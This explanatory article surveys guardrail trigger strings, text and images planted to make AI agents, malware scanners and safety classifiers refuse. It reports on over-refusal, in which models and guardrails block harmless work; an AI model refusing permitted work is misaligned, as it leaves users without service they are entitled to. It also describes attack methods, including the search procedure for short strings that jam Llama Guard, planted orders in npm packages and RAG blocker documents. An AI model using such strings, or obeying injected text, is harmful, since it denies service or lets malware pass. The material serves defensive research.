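# Guardrail trigger strings: text and images planted to make AI agents and scanners refuse

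## Refusals, safety filters and text from outside

A guardrail trigger string, or trigger text, is text that someone plants in a file, web page or other document so that an AI system reading it will refuse to continue. An image with small, deliberate changes can have the same effect. These systems run on language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, and often add safety filters that can block an exchange from outside the model. A refusal is any case in which the model or its filter declines to answer or cuts an answer off partway.

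Malware authors plant trigger strings to keep AI tools from inspecting their code. Website owners can plant them to turn away AI agents that browse on a user's behalf. Both only need to put the right words where the model will read them, without breaking into anything or persuading the model to do harm.

### How outside text reaches the model

Much of what a language model now reads comes from people other than its user. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent works through a task in steps. At each step it opens a page or runs a command, takes in the result, and picks the next step. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, opens the pages and runs the commands. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness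 as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. The harness also determines what happens when a call fails. A scanner has the same parts, but it only gives a model a file or page and asks whether it is harmful.

At each step the harness assembles a context, which is all the text and images the model gets for that step. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels. The first context holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of the tools and the user's one-line request. Two steps later, the context also holds the full text of the first hotel's website. By the end it holds a record of everything the agent has done and all three sites, so strangers have written most of it.

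Developers think of a model's input as having two parts. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, a 2025 paper on filtering such input, calls them the prompt, which the system's designer wrote and trusts, and the data, which is untrusted and includes retrieved documents, tool results and web pages. But the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A programmer can mark off the data in a database query so that the engine never treats it as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can label outside text, and vendors can train models to prioritize the real instructions, and both reduce the risk. David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks,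 and suspects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

The best-known way to exploit the gap is indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats text in outside material as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could steer applications such as Bing's chatbot without direct access to them, by placing instructions in material they were likely to retrieve. David C's example is a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

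### Two sources of refusal

Trigger text enters the context by the same route, but it sets off a refusal. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes refusals to alignment techniques and safety filters. Alignment techniques produce the trained refusal, in which the model itself writes that it cannot help, because its safety training has made that reply likely. A safety filter, or guardrail, is a separate system that checks the model's input or output and can block either.

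*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for agents between training, which shapes a model's general behaviour in advance, and guardrails, which judge each case as it arises. It describes three kinds of guardrail. Some apply hand-written rules, such as lists of keywords. Others are classifiers, which score a text for harm and block it above some threshold. The newest are language models, which reason about the whole situation before deciding. The design probably matters a good deal for trigger text, because a keyword rule fires on a word wherever it appears, whereas a guardrail that reasons could in principle recognise that a question about weapons makes no sense in the middle of a login script.

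Guardrails on current models routinely check outside material. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every request to its Fable models and check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a block. The classifiers also err on the side of blocking. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, write that Anthropic tuned them first for robustness and that harmless technical work sometimes sets them off. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic warned developers that even the long hexadecimal codes that label software versions could trigger the filter. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and people who plant trigger text can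 try to exploit it.

Because the guardrail is separate from the model, it can block an answer that the model was able to give. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), who works for the security company JFrog, describes giving several models a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm. JFrog had found trigger text at the top of the file. When a guardrail was triggered, he could first see the model's answer appearing on the screen, already pointing out the suspicious code, the attempts to disguise it and the planted text. The guardrail then deleted the answer and replaced it with a refusal. This is one company's test of one file, but it shows that a refusal can hide a correct analysis, and that a more capable model would not have helped.

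ESET, another security company, classes text of this sort as "a very simple attempt at prompt injection". The text does reach the model the way a prompt injection does, but the label describes only one of the ways it can work. The model may mistake a planted request for a real one and decline it. A guardrail may also detect the subject of the text, whether or not the model treats any of it as an instruction, so a model trained to ignore every order in outside text could still have its answer blocked.

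The response a harness receives depends on the vendor and on the source of the refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a guardrail block as a response with its "stop reason" set to refusal, and a trained refusal as ordinary text. Bricken and his co-authors, writing earlier, described both as having the same stop reason, so a careful developer would prepare for either behavior. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that a guardrail block returns HTTP status code 200, which marks a successful request, often with no content. A block can also arrive partway through an answer, in which case the developer should discard the partial text.

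Google's *Safety settings* guide for Gemini says that, by contrast, a block on the input or the answer makes the request fail with error code 400 and returns none of the blocked content. The filters that developers can adjust are off by default in recent Gemini models, but some protections, such as those for child safety, are always on. OpenAI may hold back the start of an answer while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the request stops and no text appears. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar checks in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness written for one vendor's refusals can easily misinterpret another's.

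### No answer, a wrong answer, an incomplete reading

People who want to get a file past a scanner have other options, and reports on them often run together.

One is verdict manipulation, text planted to make a scanner classify a harmful file as safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* describes an example from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. A package posing as a well-known code-checking plugin contained a line that had no function in the program and instructed its reader to forget what it knew and accept the code as legitimate. This only works if the model believes or obeys the line, which is otherwise evidence against the file.

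Another technique is to flood the context with filler. ESET mentions an npm package whose main file repeated a stock phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times. The repetition was apparently meant to fill the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, before the model reached the malicious script. Flooding might help the attacker even when everything fits, since Anthropic notes that models recall details less accurately as the context grows.

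Trigger text is meant to stop the scanner from giving any verdict, which Cohen says was the aim of the Shai-Hulud sample's author. If it works, the verdict is missing from the scanner's records. Successful verdict manipulation appears there as a confident "clean", and successful flooding appears as an accurate report on the part of the file that the model read. Trigger text is therefore the easiest of these tricks to notice, provided that the harness is set up to check for missing verdicts.

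Attackers also combine these techniques. ESET cites findings by two other security firms from a single campaign. One firm found fake system instructions alongside text meant to trigger a policy refusal, and the other found an order to report the package as clean.

### Kinds of trigger

Trigger text and altered images come in five main kinds:

- A vendor test string is a fixed string that a vendor publishes so that developers can provoke a refusal on purpose; Anthropic documented one for Claude 4 and has since retired it, according to a summary of Nick Frichette's write-up.
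- Forbidden subject matter is plain prose on a topic that models decline to discuss, like the decoy request about nuclear weapons that ESET found in a comment in a malicious script.
- An optimised string is text found by automated search, which *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2024 paper on false positives in safeguards, used to get legitimate requests blocked.
- A legal or authority notice declares the agent's activity unlawful or off limits; Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested one that cites real computer-misuse statutes.
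- An altered image carries a nearly invisible change to its pixels, which in the experiments of Shao and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions about the picture.

Optimised triggers include strings and altered images found by search, and they need not involve a guardrail. Shao and colleagues, for example, searched for the pixel changes that would make the model itself most likely to write a stock refusal. A legal notice also works on the model, by giving it grounds to decline. Forbidden subject matter can act on the model, the guardrail or both, and it is often hard to tell which from outside.

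Lee and colleagues also tested a plain order to stop. An agent that obeys such an order is following an indirect prompt injection, not refusing in the usual sense. Experiments on stopping agents tend to count both because the task ends either way.

### One file in a scanner

Whether a refusal does damage depends on what the harness does next. A system fails open if it lets an item through when a check gives no result, and fails closed if it holds the item back.

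A company might scan every npm package before its programmers may install it. Someone could upload a package containing a single file, which begins with a paragraph-long comment on a forbidden subject, followed by disguised code that steals passwords. The harness builds a context in the way Cohen describes, with a short instruction telling the model that it is a malware analyst and should list anything dangerous, followed by the whole file. The guardrail checks the whole context at once and blocks the request before the model writes anything, so the comment would have worked just as well at the bottom of the file. The harness receives a response with status code 200, a stop reason of "refusal" and an empty content field.

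Suppose the programmer who wrote the harness planned for only two outcomes, findings and no findings. The harness sees a status code that indicates success and finds no findings in the content. It records "scanned, 0 findings" and releases the package, which a colleague then installs. The company's monitoring raises no alarm because it counts only errors, and there was no error. Anthropic warns developers about this. The scanner has failed open, although nobody decided that a refusal should count as a pass.

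Given the same file and the same refusal, a more careful harness checks the stop reason first. It records "no verdict: refused", keeps the package out of reach and passes it to a human analyst or to a sandbox, a sealed-off machine where the code can run without doing harm. It does not simply try again because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, the same content sent to the same model triggers the same block. The scanner has then failed closed, and the change takes only a line or two of code.

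Similar careless harnesses also fail open. A Gemini model's block arrives as an error, which a harness may skip to get to the next file. A trained refusal arrives as a sentence of apology, and a harness that searches it for the word "malicious" finds nothing.

Some software fails open by default. OpenAI's Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to applications, lets the application continue when a check fails to run and reports that the check found nothing. The documentation calls this default "fail-safe" mode. A stricter mode raises an error instead. These modes apply to checks that fail to run, not to refusals, but a programmer handling a refusal must also choose whether to let the application continue or raise an error.

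A serious argument for failing open is that failing closed lets other people stop the work. Zhou and colleagues met this problem when they put a hard limit on how long a guardrail could deliberate. Letting actions through at the limit bypassed the safety check, and holding them back denied service to legitimate users. In the company's case, anyone able to submit packages could fill the analyst's queue with harmless ones that carry trigger text, and over-refusal would add some that nobody had tampered with. For a scanner, failing closed is usually still the better choice, because a delayed package does much less harm than a stolen password. The choice is harder for an agent in the middle of a job. If it fails closed when a web page provokes a refusal, the job stops, which is what a site owner who planted the text to keep agents out intended.

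## Short strings that make safeguards reject harmless requests

Because safeguards over-refuse, trigger text does not have to contain anything dangerous. An attacker who can measure how close harmless words come to causing a refusal can search for very short strings that cause one.

### How harmless wording becomes tied to refusal

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. One of their examples asks for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Asking for help making a video is harmless, but nothing in the training example marks the fakery as the reason for the refusal, so the model can come to link refusal with the whole sentence. They call the harmless wording a "refusal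 trigger". These triggers are a by-product of training, and nobody plants them deliberately.

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from requests in a safety training set and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request about opening one legally and securely. They then trained a variant of Llama 3 that refused almost nothing. Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the stripped requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Even when the training put 80% of its weight on answering ordinary harmless questions, the model refused 71%. GPT-4o also rewrote the stripped requests to be less and less like the originals, and the refusal rate fell slowly, reaching 45% on the loosest rewrites.

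The remedy the researchers tried is better evidence for the mechanism than the refusal rates are. They replaced the harmless half of the training data, about 22,000 general questions, with 248 stripped requests paired with helpful answers. The retrained Llama 3 variant's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on grade-school maths problems and from 99% to 5% on a set of SQL database tasks. The model also became somewhat less safe, as the share of harmful requests that got through on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8%. It still refused 59% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, up from 17% before any safety training. The mechanism probably carries over to commercial models, but the rates do not. These were small models that the researchers retrained themselves, and no commercial model refuses nearly every maths problem.

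Training against prompt injection can produce the same fault. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined models trained this way and separate guardrails that screen text for injected instructions. In one test, they put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The training may be partly working as intended, because an injected instruction also looks like a second task added after the first. The refusals are still awkward for agents, because the outside material they read usually comes late in the context.

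The same researchers tested the guardrails on 113 harmless prompts containing three words typical of attacks. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, rejected 58.5% of them, against 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. When the three words were deleted from the 113 prompts, it still rejected 47.7%, so the words accounted for only about 11 points of the gap, and other differences between the two sets of prompts accounted for the rest. Deleting the words lowered the rejection rate from 53.9% to 23.8% for a classifier from the company ProtectAI, and from 11.5% to 1.7% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

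In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found a similar spread with 61 pieces of harmless technical documentation that used security vocabulary, such as advice on overriding a timeout setting. The undefended models refused none of them, while versions trained to resist injection refused between 25% and 71%. Meta's own defended model, Meta SecAlign, refused only 0.2% of harmless text. That figure cannot come from the same 61 items, because one refusal would be 1.6%. The comparison is therefore loose, but it suggests that developers can avoid the fault.

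### Refusal inside the model

As a model reads, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers, or "direction", that accompanies a behaviour, then add or remove it to see what changes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises the main results on refusal. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls refusal. Removing it made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues later found many directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

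The last result matters for trigger text because it means a model could in principle refuse something without representing it as harmful. Work on over-refusal supports this. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reproduced the single direction, and removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Along that direction, however, the harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were grouped with the requests it answered, not with the harmful ones. This fits Xue and colleagues' account, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles training examples. They also found that refused harmless questions produced activations closer to those of the stripped requests than answered questions did.

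Researchers have not settled whether the different kinds of refusal share one mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. In all of these experiments, researchers altered numbers inside the model, which someone planting text in a file cannot do. The results make it plausible that text could push a model into refusing for no good reason, but they don't show which text would.

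Refusal also depends on whether a model has tools to use. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with tools they were told to use. With tools, refusals fell in all eight models, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 94% of the requests to refusing under 10%. Much of the drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even when the instructions still asked for a reply in prose. The researchers could still detect whether a request was harmful from the models' internal activations almost as well as before, but the models needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused.

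A passage that makes a chatbot refuse may therefore do nothing to an agent running on the same model, which is a problem for anyone trying to stop an agent by provoking a trained refusal. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the harmful text was the user's own request rather than part of a web page or file that a tool had fetched. The result also doesn't apply to guardrails, which only classify text and have no task of their own to carry out.

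### Searching for a string that blocks everything

Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao of the University of Michigan gave an early full description of the attack in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, first posted in October 2024 and revised in April 2025. They asked whether an attacker could deny users service by making a safeguard reject their harmless requests. Most research on attacking safeguards had looked for harmful requests that a safeguard would let through.

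Their setting has a server, a user and an attacker. The server runs a language model behind a safeguard. The user's software wraps each question in a prompt template, a block of standard text stored in a settings file, and sends the result to the server. The attacker cannot touch the server but can slip a short string into the template, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the user's software or by publishing a template that people copy. In the "white-box" version of the attack, the attacker also has the safeguard's parameters, as anyone does with an open-weight guardrail. In the "black-box" version the attacker can only send requests and read the replies. (They tested a training-time variant too, in which the attacker poisons the data used to fine-tune the model.)

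This attacker needs more access than someone who posts a web page. The paper mentions that if an agent appends a file's contents to its prompt, whoever controls the file could add the string, but its experiments do not test this route.

The goal has a simple formal statement. Let f be the safeguard, with f = 1 when it flags a request as unsafe and f = 0 when it lets the request pass. Let u be the user's question, t the clean template and t′ the template with the string added. For every harmless question u in a test set, the attacker wants

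f(u + t) = 0 and f(u + t′) = 1.

Under the first condition, a question that the safeguard would have rejected anyway does not count as a success. The words "for every" make the problem hard because the attacker does not know what the user will ask.

A string that simply asked for bomb-making instructions would meet both conditions fairly often. Anyone who opened the template would see it, though, so the search also rewards strings that are short and do not look harmful. It scores each candidate string a with a loss, where lower is better:

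loss(a) = average cross-entropy + w₁ × length(a)² + w₂ × similarity(a, a₀)

The cross-entropy term, averaged over a sample of harmless requests, is small when the safeguard is very likely to output "unsafe" for a request with the string attached. Length is in characters. The last term measures how close the string's meaning is to a₀, the openly harmful request that the search started from. The researchers set w₁ to 0.0001 and w₂ to 0.1. The length penalty is therefore 0.16 for a 40-character string and 3.24 for a 180-character string, while the similarity term can add at most 0.1, so length has more influence on which strings the search favors. When the researchers ran an existing search method, it produced strings averaging 179 characters without these additions and 40 with them.

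In the white-box version the search runs as follows:

1. From a collection of openly harmful requests, pick the one that works best as a starting string on 12 harmless prompts.
2. Use the safeguard's gradients, which show how changing each token would change the output, to propose 24 replacements of single tokens. Use its attention values, which show how much each token contributed to the output, to propose 8 deletions.
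3. Throw out any candidate that blocks too few of the 12 prompts (the cut-off was 60%), and keep the one with the lowest loss.
4. Repeat, and at the end return the best string from any round.

The gradient step comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers devised to get models to answer harmful requests. The black-box version has no access to gradients or attention values, so it randomly swaps, deletes and reorders words and scores each candidate by how many test prompts it causes the safeguard to reject.

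In one example, the search started with a readable request about explosives and reduced it to 25 characters after 43 rounds. The result was mostly meaningless fragments, with one violent word still recognisable. When the researchers attached this string to a logic puzzle about assigning employees to departments, Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guardrail from Meta, flagged the puzzle as unsafe and categorised it as child exploitation.

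### How well the strings worked

Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested the strings on harmless prompts that the search had not used, covering general questions, programming, maths, logic and reading comprehension. They ran each experiment 20 times and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each target rejected for each position of the string.

| Target | Attacker's access | String at the end | String at the start | Random position |
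|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | white-box | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | white-box | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | white-box | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | white-box | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | black-box | 85.1 | 86.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | black-box | 52.7 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | black-box | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

The strings that blocked 98.8% of prompts on Llama Guard 3 were about 40 characters long. Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to attack than the one before, which the researchers attributed to developers paying little attention to false positives. A blocklist of offensive words would not have helped much. When the search was limited to English words that were not on a list of toxic words, the strings grew to about 49 characters but still blocked 97.6% of prompts.

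Llama Guard 3 blocks relatively few harmless prompts when nothing is added to them, so these results do not mean that it is unusually quick to block. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much of a system's refusing comes from its guardrail, tested it on such prompts. From the paper's figures, it blocked about 1% of ordinary prompts and about 10% of those chosen to look harmful. WildGuard, another open guardrail, blocked about 13% and 78%. A low false-positive rate in normal use therefore gives little assurance about how a guardrail will behave once someone has searched for its weak points.

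Two of the findings suggest that the strings would be less effective in a file or web page. They worked best at a fixed position, which suits a template, but someone who plants text in a document does not control what the harness puts before or after it. They also worked better on short prompts, and the longest prompts tested were about 3,000 characters. Many source files are longer, and an agent's context is often far longer. A 40-character string could easily have less effect there, though nobody seems to have measured it.

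The strings also transferred poorly to other models. Those made for Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2, a close relative, to reject 65.8% of prompts. The rate was 54.8% on Vicuna, an older open-weight chat model, and 0.7% on GPT-4o.

### What the countermeasures cost

Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two defences originally developed to stop harmful requests from getting past safeguards. One randomly alters the input, since changing some characters may stop an optimised string from working. The other adds a second optimised string to counteract the first. Neither reduced the white-box attack's success rate below 40%.

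The side effects outweighed that partial gain. With the counter-string, or with one form of random alteration, the guardrail caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests when nobody was attacking it. It also rejected over 10% of harmless ones. The researchers conclude that either defence leaves the guardrail ineffective.

They did not test a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, though they mention such filters as a known defence. Such a filter is well suited to catching meaningless fragments, and it might work well on ordinary prose. Source code is harder because keys, hashes and compressed data also get low probabilities, and a scanner for malicious packages processes a lot of them.

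They advise looking for the string by hand when an unusual number of requests fail. This is reasonable when the string is in the user's own template, because deleting it solves the problem. But the operator of a scanner or browsing agent cannot clean up other people's files in advance.

### Does reasoning protect a model?

The same black-box search blocked 52.7% of GPT-3.5's prompts but only 15.5% of GPT-4o's. Better safety training is a likely reason for the difference. Zhang, Xiong and Mao hypothesize that GPT-4o resisted because it is a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, and that meaningless words disturb those steps less. But neither model is a reasoning model. OpenAI built GPT-4o to answer directly and introduced its reasoning models as a separate line, beginning with o1.

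The way the black-box search worked probably explains some of the low figure. It took replacement words from a list of those that came up often in the white-box runs, so they were words that had worked on open-weight models. It also kept any candidate that blocked at least 10% of its test prompts, while the white-box search required 60%. The researchers observe that the black-box search tended to delete words to improve its length score, which left the strings shorter and weaker. Those for GPT-4o averaged about 16 characters. An attacker who spent longer searching might get a higher figure.

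The targets also had different tasks. Llama Guard 3 labels every request as safe or unsafe, so the string only has to change that one label. GPT-4o answers questions and can ignore a few stray words at the end of one. This difference cannot fully explain the results, though, because the white-box attack blocked nearly every request sent to Vicuna, which also answers questions.

The closest thing to a direct test of whether reasoning helps comes from images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made nearly invisible changes to harmless pictures so that guardrails would reject any request containing them. One of their four targets, ShieldVLM, reasons about the picture and text together before deciding. With full access to its parameters, they got it to reject between 70% and 77% of harmless requests, depending on the image set and the size of the change. The other three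 guardrails rejected between 74% and 86%. ShieldVLM had the lowest rate in every comparison, so reasoning may help a little, but it did not stop the attack.

A test with an altered photograph doesn't settle the original hypothesis, which was about nonsense words. That would require testing the text attack on a text guardrail that reasons, and no such test appears to have been published. Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Guardrails that reason typically go through a list of risks, assess each and weigh the evidence before reaching a verdict. Zhou and colleagues searched for ordinary-looking text that makes this deliberation as long as possible, which can delay an agent without causing a refusal.

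### Newer guardrails

The study by Shi and colleagues also comes closest to repeating the Michigan work on newer systems. They describe deliberately triggering false alarms as unexplored, although the text version had been public for almost two years. Their attack addresses the same problem, that the attacker cannot know what the user will ask. They tuned each picture against sample questions and also pushed the guardrail's internal representation of it towards those of many unsafe images at once. With the larger of the two changes they allowed, the altered pictures made Llama Guard 3 Vision reject 83% to 84% of realistic requests.

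The image attack has similar strengths and weaknesses to the text attack. Pictures made for one guardrail triggered another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the guardrails' different image encoders. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs lowered the success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61.4%.

For text, the evidence on newer guardrails covers only ordinary suspicious words, not strings found by search. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injection. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one or two such words and 2.65% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 3.54% of those with three, and Granite, the worst of the group, flagged 10.62%. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts.

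These low rates are weak evidence about how well the attack works. Llama Guard 3 flagged just 0.88% of the three-word prompts in the same test, yet optimised strings raised its rate to 98.8%. The words in NotInject are also typical of injected instructions, whereas most of these guardrails look for harmful subjects such as violence or weapons. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, notes a warning from NotInject's creators that prompts seeded with chosen words may also understate everyday over-refusal on realistic text.

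No published study seems to have run the text attack on Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or the private classifiers that guard current commercial models. Llama Guard 4 may well be vulnerable, because the first three versions became successively easier to attack and anyone can download its parameters. An application that runs a downloadable guardrail unmodified should probably count as exposed. Private guardrails are much harder to attack, because strings made for another system may do almost nothing and searching without access to the parameters takes a query for every guess. GPT-4o is several generations old, so its 15.5% is a weak guide to current models, which could be more or less vulnerable. Optimised suffixes have also failed against web agents.

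An attacker facing a private system can skip the search and write openly about a forbidden subject, but such text is easy to spot. It may also fail against a model trained to refuse. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), which plants forbidden requests in documents that a model retrieves, warns that the model may ignore a request surrounded by relevant passages and answer the user's question. Its method therefore adds wording that draws the model's attention to the planted request.

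## Documents and images that make a model decline harmless questions

Users can unknowingly bring a trigger into the context by asking a question that leads the software to fetch a planted document, or by uploading a picture that someone has altered. Two groups of researchers built controlled attacks of these kinds in 2024. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov planted "blocker documents" in the collections that question-answering systems search. Shao and colleagues altered images with a method they called MLLM-Refusal. Most of the models the two groups attacked were small even then, so later tests are a better guide to today's threat than the original success rates.

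### How a blocker document works

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions from a collection of documents, such as customer reviews or a company's internal files. An embedding model turns every document and question into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. The system picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's (usually five documents in these experiments) and puts them in the language model's context.

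An outsider who can add documents to a system can try to suppress a particular answer. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Their attacker can add and edit one document and send the system questions, but cannot change the other documents and does not know which models the system uses. The attacker must also know the exact wording of the victim's question, which is most realistic when questions come from a standard form.

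A blocker document has two parts. The first is a copy of the question, which gets the document retrieved. The system included the document among the five it retrieved for that question more than 97% of the time, and never retrieved it for any other test question. The second part has to stop the model from answering, even though the other four documents may contain the answer.

The researchers tried three ways of producing the second part. One was a plain order to ignore the other documents and give a stock refusal, which is an indirect prompt injection. Another was to have GPT-4 Turbo write a passage of about 30 words that would lead a model to decline. These passages usually contained no order. One, for a question about where a film was shot, just said that details of the location were elusive. The third was an automated search:

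1. Start with 50 tokens, all exclamation marks.
2. Pick a position at random and try 32 replacement tokens there.
3. Plant each version, ask the system the question, and measure how close its response is in meaning to a chosen stock refusal.
4. Keep the version that came closest and repeat. Stop when the response contains "I don't know", when 100 rounds have brought no change, or after 1,000 rounds.

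This method needs only the system's replies, unlike a gradient-based search. It took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 edits and 5,000 questions for each document. A public review site would probably notice so much activity, and it would also have to re-index the document after every edit.

### What counts as a non-answer

The search aimed for one of three stock responses: that the documents did not contain enough information, that an answer might encourage harm, or that an answer would be false or misleading. The researchers counted a question as "jammed" if the system answered it, correctly or not, before they planted the document but did not answer it afterwards. They used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the responses, along with a check for the words "I don't know".

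Any non-answer counted as a success, whichever response the search had aimed for. The system's own instructions told the model to say "I don't know" when it could not answer, and the search stopped as soon as those words appeared. In many of the successes, the model was therefore probably saying it didn't know, rather than giving a trained refusal. The user gets no answer either way, but the results are weaker evidence about trigger text that depends on safety training.

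The table shows the percentage of questions jammed in one set-up, which used a sample of real search questions, a collection of Wikipedia text and the Contriever embedding model. "Ignorance" and "harm" refer to the stock responses that the planted text was meant to produce.

| Model | Search: ignorance | Search: harm | Order: ignorance | Order: harm | GPT-4 text: ignorance | GPT-4 text: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
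| Llama 2 7B | 61 | 68 | 87 | 80 | 47 | 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60 | 56 | 87 | 61 | 47 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 73 | 73 | 47 | 53 | 33 |
| Vicuna 7B | 45 | 51 | 77 | 82 | 28 | 19 |
| Vicuna 13B | 50 | 42 | 86 | 50 | 20 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 34 | 45 | 82 | 21 | 29 | 19 |

Ordering a model to say it didn't know the answer worked best here. Most of the models were less likely to follow an order to say that answering would be harmful, and Mistral's rate fell from 82% to 21%. On a larger collection of web pages, the text found by search worked better than the plain order in about two-thirds of the comparisons.

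Documents made for one model rarely worked on another. They jammed at most 19% of questions when the researchers swapped one small model for another, and at most 13% on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also ran the search directly against three commercial models, with ten questions each, and jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o.

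Safety training may make jamming easier. Llama 2 7B was the easiest model to jam, and several safety benchmarks ranked it the safest of the models compared. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a model trained to avoid harmful answers is more inclined to give no answer. This fits other researchers' findings on over-refusal, but a handful of models is too few to establish the link.

### Defences against blocker documents

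The text found by search is gibberish, which makes it easy for a perplexity filter to detect. Its average perplexity was 291, against 16 for ordinary documents in the collection. Rewording the user's question also helped. The system usually still retrieved the blocker document, but the share of questions jammed fell to between 2% and 16%. The cost was that 5% to 14% of questions that the system could answer in their original wording went unanswered after rewording, with no attack under way. (Rewording rescued a similar number that it had failed to answer before.)

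Retrieving more documents weakens the effect of the planted one, but the size of the drop varies by model. Retrieving ten documents instead of three cut the rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna 7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama 2 7B.

StruQ, which trains models to resist prompt injection, made two of three models much less likely to obey a planted order. But it made the text found by search more effective in eight of nine comparisons, in one case raising the refusal rate from 25% to 65%. StruQ also left a Llama 3 model refusing most harmless questions that came second in a prompt, and the same fault may explain the higher refusal rates here. SecAlign, a related method, cut the refusal rate for the text found by search to between 5% and 20%. Each test used only 20 questions, so one question changes a rate by five percentage points.

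### Later tests of planted documents

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested all three methods on GPT-4o mini. On five standard sets of questions, planted orders succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, passages written by a model 62% to 99%, and text found by search 35% to 80%. These rates are far higher than the original study found for the same model. A likely reason is the number of planted documents. The original attacker could add only one, whereas the benchmark's near-perfect retrieval scores on some question sets suggest that planted texts often filled all five places, leaving the model nothing else to read.

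Success rates fell sharply when the researchers added more documents containing the correct answer. With a moderate number of additions, no method succeeded more than 13% of the time, and with a large number, none exceeded 5%. In most cases the planted texts no longer ranked in the top five. A blocker document therefore works much better against an obscure fact than against one that many pages repeat.

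The benchmark's results for perplexity filtering differ from the original study's. Its filter did not lower the success rate of the searched text, which was 59% without the filter and 63% with it. The two filters may have used different thresholds. Two other defences, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, change how the system uses what it retrieves, and they cut the success rates of all three attacks to 8% or less. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested ten leading models of the time. All were substantially vulnerable on one of the standard question sets, though Claude was noticeably less vulnerable than the rest.

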